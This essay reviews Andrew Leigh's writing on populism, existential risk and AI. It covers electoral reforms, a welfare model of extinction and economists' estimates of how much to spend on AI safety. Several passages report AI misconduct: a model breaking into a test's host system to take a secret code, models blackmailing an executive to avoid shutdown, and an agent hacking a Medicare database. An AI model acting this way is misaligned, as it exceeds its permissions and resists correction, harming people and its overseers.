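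Not all populists agree with Trump. Salon's *Hoax* (2026) describes calls for AI regulation from both parties at the time of his remarks. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator with a populist style, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing compulsory federal testing of the most advanced AI systems. Sanders, one of Leigh's examples of a populist, called that year for a halt to building new AI data centres. Hostility to elites can lead a politician to dismiss warnings about AI, but it can also lead a politician to demand strict rules for the people building it, because the owners of AI companies are very rich and easy to cast as a corrupt elite.

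### Fixing politics

Leigh's remedies are mostly reforms to American elections. He would make voting compulsory, hold elections at weekends, and have independent bodies draw electoral boundaries. He favours ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, and better civics education. He would also reform the Electoral College, which can give the presidency to a candidate who loses the popular vote.

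For Americans, compulsory voting is the most radical of these remedies. Leigh defended it to Carroll as a civic duty like jury service or filling in the census. Australia's fine for not voting is less than an hour's average wage, but Leigh thinks it is enough to make people feel they should turn up. Compulsory voting raises turnout and makes the electorate more representative of the population.

Evans replied that Australia has had compulsory voting, weekend polling, independent redistricting and ranked-choice voting for decades. He accepted that they may have spared the country some of populism's worst excesses, but saw no sign that they had produced competent, far-sighted government. Brazil is an even harder case for Leigh's remedies, since it has compulsory voting and Sunday elections and still elected Bolsonaro.

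Leigh identifies five causes of populism but does little to address them, as another reviewer of the book complained. This is the underlying problem, because populists can win fair elections in strong democracies and change the rules afterwards. None of his voting reforms would bring back lost factory jobs, for example. Electoral College reform does address luck, and it would have kept Trump out in 2016, when he lost the popular vote, but not in 2024, when he won it.

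Coyne made a similar point in his review for the Independent Institute. Leigh seems to assume that leaders shape what voters want, but even if more people voted and knew more about civics, they might still choose a populist. Overruling them would be the kind of authoritarianism Leigh fears. Coyne also warned that governments tend to keep the powers they gain in an emergency, so a campaign against existential risk could itself damage democracy. This danger is real, as some populists took emergency powers during Covid.

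Coyne would rely more on ordinary citizens, and he cites the historian Lawrence Wittner's work on how the disarmament movement pressed governments not to use nuclear weapons. The movement is a good example of what citizens can do, but it succeeded by changing what governments did, so Leigh is still right that governments have to act.

’t Hart thought the reforms sensible but far too small for the dangers Leigh had described. He compared them to the end of Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth*, where Gore tells readers who have just learned of a climate catastrophe to turn down the thermostat. He contrasted them with the Israeli policy scholar Yehezkel Dror's proposal for a global directorate of highly trained technocrats with the military power to enforce its decisions. Dror's plan matches the scale of the problem, but it would create an unaccountable world power, which is closer to a permanent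 global tyranny than anything a nationalist populist is likely to build. Leigh's modest reforms look more sensible by comparison.

Carroll doubted that the reforms could pass, because once one American party backed them, the other would oppose them. Leigh answered that the reforms need leaders who put the national interest ahead of their party's. He conceded that this was hard to imagine while almost three-quarters of Republican voters believed that Trump had won the 2020 election.

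Despite his doubts, Evans was more forgiving than 't Hart. He had spent decades arguing for better policy and knew how hard it is to change minds, but he thought that pessimism is self-defeating and that rational arguments have to be made relentlessly, however unexciting they seem. Public attitudes can shift surprisingly quickly, as they did on gay marriage. This is a fair defence of Leigh's decision to make the case, but persuasion changed those attitudes. Australians had already been voting on Saturdays for generations, so the example doesn't show that weekend voting would help.

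## What does the book say about AI, and how has Leigh's case changed since?

The title of Leigh's AI chapter, "The last invention", comes from an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking in the Second World War. As The Conversation recounts, Good observed in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. People would then have nothing left to invent, provided the machines were docile enough to tell us how to keep them under control.

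According to one reviewer of the book, Leigh says a person playing chess or Go against a computer has about the same chance as a regular guy boxing Tyson Fury. A machine that far ahead of us at everything would create a control problem, because we would have to restrain something able to outwit us. It would also create a "King Midas" problem. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Similarly, a machine told to maximise human happiness might drug everybody.

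The reviewer also quotes Leigh's comparison between encoding altruism in a computer and writing a watertight tax code. The comparison is a good one because well-paid advisers search tax codes for arrangements that follow the wording but defeat the purpose, and a superintelligence would be better at this than any accountant. If anything, Leigh understates the difficulty, since Parliament can close a tax loophole the following year, but a machine that had escaped human control might not let anyone correct it.

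Leigh's preferred solution comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to be altruistic, humble and observant. An altruistic machine aims only to give people what they want. A humble machine is unsure what that is, and an observant one learns it by watching what people do. Humility matters most for safety, because a machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, whereas an uncertain one can treat the attempt as evidence that it has misunderstood. Leigh told Information Age in 2022 that Russell's approach made more sense to him than trying to encode every human value. But people often act against their own interests, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. Leigh himself warned four years later that a machine copying our behaviour might reproduce impulses we would reject on reflection.

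His other remedies are political. He wants a ban on weapons that kill autonomously, more collaboration between countries and, if necessary, enforceable treaties. Information Age reports that he also likes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", under which whoever first builds a superintelligence would share it with the rest of humanity, so the invention should not get a twenty-year patent. Sharing would prevent a monopoly, but it would also give more people access to a dangerous system. Leigh's basic rule was to "build the guardrails before the highway", because a superintelligence able to improve itself would be unstoppable.

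### From the book to the lecture

Leigh kept returning to the subject after Labor won office. In *Has the Creation of Superintelligent AI Set Us on the Path* (2025), he reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Sydney Morning Herald. He opened with a test in which OpenAI asked a model to break into a computer and retrieve a secret code. The target computer was offline by mistake, so the model, which nobody had programmed to cheat, broke into the system hosting the test and copied the code from there.

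Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would destroy humanity without hating it, much as builders destroy ants' nests. In his book, Leigh had hoped that we could give such a machine preferences like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares think this cannot work while nobody fully understands how AI systems operate. Leigh reported their objection without answering it. He placed them "well outside the mainstream", but thought that if they were even close to right, the danger deserved far more public discussion.

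The review lists several people's estimates of the chance that a superintelligence would be catastrophic, from 10 per cent for Ord to 95 per cent for Yudkowsky. Leigh's figure for Ord is too low, because Ord's 10 per cent allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence. Ord puts the chance at 20 per cent if somebody does.

Leigh made his fullest case on 21 May 2026 in the Giblin Lecture, "The economics of human extinction". That morning, in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Ryk Goddard, Hobart Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026), he said that a typical AI researcher puts the chance of superintelligence ending the world at around 5 per cent, and that he would not board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison leaves out a large part of the decision, because people who refuse that flight can take another, while forgoing advanced AI might mean forgoing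 cures for diseases that would otherwise kill them.

### Extinction in an economist's formula

Leigh's first aim in the lecture was to show that extinction differs in kind from a very bad recession. He used a standard formula for the welfare of a society over time:

*W* = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−*ρt*) *u*(*c*ₜ) *S*ₜ d*t*

Here *u*(*c*ₜ) is the wellbeing people get from what they consume at time *t*, and e^(−*ρt*) discounts it at a yearly rate *ρ*. *S*ₜ is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. The integral adds up this discounted wellbeing over all future time, and E averages the result over possible futures. Consumption recovers after a recession, but extinction makes *S*ₜ zero permanently, so nothing after that date adds to the total.

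If a society enjoys 100 units of wellbeing a year and discounts the future at 1 per cent, its whole future is worth 10,000 units. A depression that halved everyone's wellbeing for ten years would reduce that total by about 480 units, whereas immediate extinction would eliminate all 10,000, a loss about 21 times as large. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, extinction would be only about five times as bad as the depression. Leigh's formula therefore matches his beliefs about extinction only if the discount rate is low, which fits his objection to discounting lives at the usual rates.

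He then set out a model of what determines the risk. The probability of extinction, *p*, rises with the stock of dangerous capability, *A*, and falls with defensive capacity, *D*. For AI, *A* includes more powerful and autonomous models, better hacking and faster AI-assisted research. *D* includes research on aligning AI with human aims, work on understanding how models reach their decisions, testing, monitoring, and institutions willing to delay a release. If *M* is the effort a society puts into safety, its effect on the risk is:

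d*p*/d*M* = (∂*p*/∂*A*)(∂*A*/∂*M*) + (∂*p*/∂*D*)(∂*D*/∂*M*)

Both terms on the right are negative. Effort can lower the risk by restraining dangerous capability, which would otherwise raise it, and by building defences.

The model helps sort policies, but it contains no numbers, and one technology can add to both stocks. Faster DNA synthesis, for example, helps people make both vaccines and weapons. Leigh also said that risk grows if *A* grows faster than *D*, which does not strictly follow. If risk is much more sensitive to defence than to capability, a modest improvement in defence could outweigh a larger increase in capability.

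### Why we spend too little on survival

Leigh gave five reasons to expect too little spending on safety. Future generations have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot vote, sue or buy insurance. Every country benefits when one country makes the world safer, so each is tempted to leave the expense to others. Companies and governments gain profit or power from more capable technology, while much of the benefit of safety work goes to rivals and later generations. The risks are hard to measure, so policymakers may underestimate them. Politicians also get little credit for preventing disasters.

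The first reason depends on counting people who do not yet exist, but the others would apply even if we cared only about people alive today. This makes the lecture's argument stronger than the book's. The point about measurement is the weakest, because policymakers could also overestimate a risk they cannot measure. Leigh had a better argument for caution under uncertainty, which is that humanity cannot learn from its own extinction and try again.

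AI companies have a commercial reason to make their products obey instructions, since customers will not pay for a program that ignores what they ask. But customers are mostly paying for everyday reliability, and they have little reason to pay extra to reduce a tiny chance of a disaster that would affect everyone.

Extinction risk may also discourage saving for the future, a problem Leigh did not list. People who expect the world to end have less reason to invest in anything long-term, including safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that the risk of human extinction is an unavoidable part of the discount rate and makes people more impatient. In Leigh's formula, a steady yearly chance of extinction has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Ord's estimate of one in six per century adds only about 0.18 percentage points to the annual discount rate, but the effect would be much larger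 if people came to expect a catastrophe within a decade or two.

### How much should we spend?

Leigh said the Stanford economist Charles Jones had calculated that a country should spend more than 8 per cent of its GDP every year on reducing existential risk from AI. The figure comes from Jones's "baseline selfish calibration", which gives no weight to future generations.

The calculation starts from what people will pay for safety. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and US government agencies put it at about $10 million. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the next 20 years, removing that risk would be worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is $5,000 a year over the 20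 years, or about 6 per cent of America's GDP per head of $85,000.

No programme would remove the whole risk, though. If one cut it from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would be worth $10,000 a person, or $500 a year. If it cut the risk only to 0.99 per cent, it would be worth $50 a year. So the answer depends heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, and nobody has good evidence on that.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) dealt with this by trying many assumptions. In his central case, AI has a one-time 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Society can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of what can be eliminated. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Leigh's 8 per cent is the average over 10 million simulations in which Jones varied the assumptions,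 so it includes much more pessimistic assumptions about what spending can achieve.

The results varied widely around that average. The best amount to spend was zero in about a third of the simulations and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of them. Jones also derives a rough test for whether to spend anything. He multiplies the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in his central case) by the number of years available (10) and by the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). The result is 3, and spending is worthwhile if it is above 1. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and a selfish society should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

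But Jones was cautious about the size of the risk. His simulations allowed it to be anywhere from zero to 2 per cent, far below the 5 or 10 per cent that AI researchers typically gave in the survey Leigh cites. When Jones raised the top of the range to 10 per cent, average spending rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP. He told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that he could not name the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is already more than $310 billion a year, and 8 per cent is about $2.5 trillion. The case for spending much more is strong, but 8 per cent is not a practical budget, because it is hard to imagine safety research absorbing so much money without becoming less effective.

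Economists disagree about whether to develop transformative AI at all. Leigh told his audience that in some versions of the model in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a typical person would prefer that nobody developed it. But Jones had earlier found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced ordinary deaths. Other economists suggest that faster growth might be safer, because it would get humanity through the dangerous period sooner and make it rich enough to afford protection. Leigh did not choose between these models. He asked governments to judge each new technology by its effect on the yearly chance of catastrophe as well as on output.

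### What Leigh would do about AI

Leigh cited an experiment by the AI company Anthropic as evidence that the danger was more than theoretical. A model handling a company's email found messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most other leading models also resorted to blackmail most of the time. The researchers had contrived the situation, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would behave this way in ordinary use, but nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone.

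Leigh's first proposal was to limit or closely scrutinise AI systems that help to build their successors, because he feared that the leading developer could otherwise get so far ahead that outside checks stopped working. He was also attracted to "wise AI", a proposal by the psychologist Samuel Johnson and colleagues for systems that recognise the limits of their knowledge and weigh competing perspectives. The proposal closely resembles the humble machine in his book and has a similar weakness, because a system can be very good at judging what it knows and still pursue the wrong goals.

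He also called for more safety research, testing before release, monitoring and international transparency. Australia, the United States and the European Union are among the ten members of a network of AI safety institutes that share research and testing. Leigh thought Australia would have more influence in the network by excelling in one area, such as cyber security or biosecurity, than by attempting everything.

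These proposals are sensible but less demanding than the book's. Leigh did not call for an enforceable treaty or a ban on autonomous weapons, and he did not say who should scrutinise self-improving systems or whether companies would have to cooperate. His position in government may explain some of this. In *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, a news report on the lecture, De Silva noted that the government had planned mandatory guardrails for AI but then decided to rely on existing laws. Leigh was among the senior Labor figures who had argued for light regulation. One can consistently want few rules for ordinary chatbots and strict ones for systems that could escape control, but it is awkward for a minister with that record to repeat on the radio, as Leigh did that morning, that the guardrails must come before the highway.

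Crispin Hull, in *Weakness of economics of extinction*, a newspaper column published in July 2026, took the lecture as proof that conventional economics cannot handle the subject. He reasoned that extinction has an infinite cost, so avoiding it is worth an infinite price, and governments therefore refuse to consider it. He overlooked that Leigh's formula gives a finite loss if the discount rate is above zero and wellbeing does not grow too fast, and that Jones's method gives a definite budget. Hull was more convincing when he complained that people who profit from dangerous activities leave the cost to future generations. He wanted the economics of extinction to help rein in the billionaires who do this, which is more confrontational than anything in the lecture.

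### Where did populism go?

Leigh never used the words "populism" or "populist" in the lecture, although populism was half the book's argument. He still cited the book and repeated its Columbus example and one-in-six estimate, but he now blamed the neglect of catastrophic risk on market failure and the weak political rewards for prevention. Hull brought back the politicians Leigh had left out, criticising Donald Trump and Australia's right-wing One Nation party over fossil fuels.

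Leigh has not explained the omission. He may have been catering to his audience of economists, who would expect an argument about incentives. He was also a minister in a government that has to work with Trump's, whereas he wrote the book in opposition, and that may have made him more cautious. The narrower subject may also have mattered. He concentrated on AI and engineered pandemics, and the companies racing to build advanced AI would face much the same commercial pressure under a mainstream government.

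Leigh may have changed his mind, but he did not retract anything. Part of his old worry survives in a different form. In the book, he feared that populists would use technology to entrench themselves in power. In the lecture, he feared that any government or company controlling a superintelligence, whoever leads it, could gain so great an advantage that elections, competition and diplomacy would no longer restrain it. The new explanation also accounts better for the poor record of mainstream governments, which the populism thesis leaves largely unexplained.

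### AI's values and Australia's laws

In *What Should AI Love?* (2026), a speech at the National Press Club in Canberra on 7 October, Leigh discussed extinction in one sentence. He said some of the people building the most advanced models now believe rogue superintelligence could end humanity, and that Australia's AI Safety Institute was working on this and other dangers. He spent more time on loneliness. In one survey, 23 per cent of Generation Z Australians said they would sometimes rather stay at home with a chatbot than go out with friends.

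Leigh's main question was which values should guide AI. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents setting out how their models should behave, and he pointed out that somebody has to decide what a system does when its principles conflict. Drawing on an encyclical by Pope Leo, he said AI should strengthen people's independence and their relationships with one another. In the book, he had hoped that machines would learn our values by observing us. He now recognised that companies were writing down many of those values, but he did not say who else should help decide them.

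Leigh also warned that AI systems would be a hundred times as capable by 2030. He seems to have extrapolated from the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, which he said had doubled roughly every seven months. At that pace, the length would rise about a hundredfold by the middle of 2030, but an agent that can complete a task a hundred times as long is not necessarily a hundred times as capable.

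Leigh is no longer unusual among ministers in talking about extinction. In *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction from the technology*, Lynch (2026) reported in December that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had suggested he was worried about it too. Leigh's influence on Australian policy is hard to see. Capital Brief noted that he is one of only two Labor MPs outside the party's factions, which limits his power. The government's chief champion of AI is another assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, who commented on a draft of the Giblin Lecture.

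Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, wrote that the government had moved from caution to enthusiasm about AI over two years. Some in Labor wanted to offer AI companies legal exemptions, while others wanted much tighter control. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI to coordinate policy and a plan for mandatory rules on large data centres. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), operators would have to put as much power into the grid as they use and meet water-efficiency standards. These rules address real concerns, but they would not help prevent a superintelligence from escaping control.

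The government returned to compulsory safety rules after a rogue OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare database in June, an incident described in So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that companies would have to disclose security breaches and submit their most advanced models to independent checks. The rules would legally require some of the testing Leigh had recommended. The timing also fits his complaint about the politics of prevention, since the government acted after a visible failure. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) adds that the regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government has not set a date for introducing the legislation.
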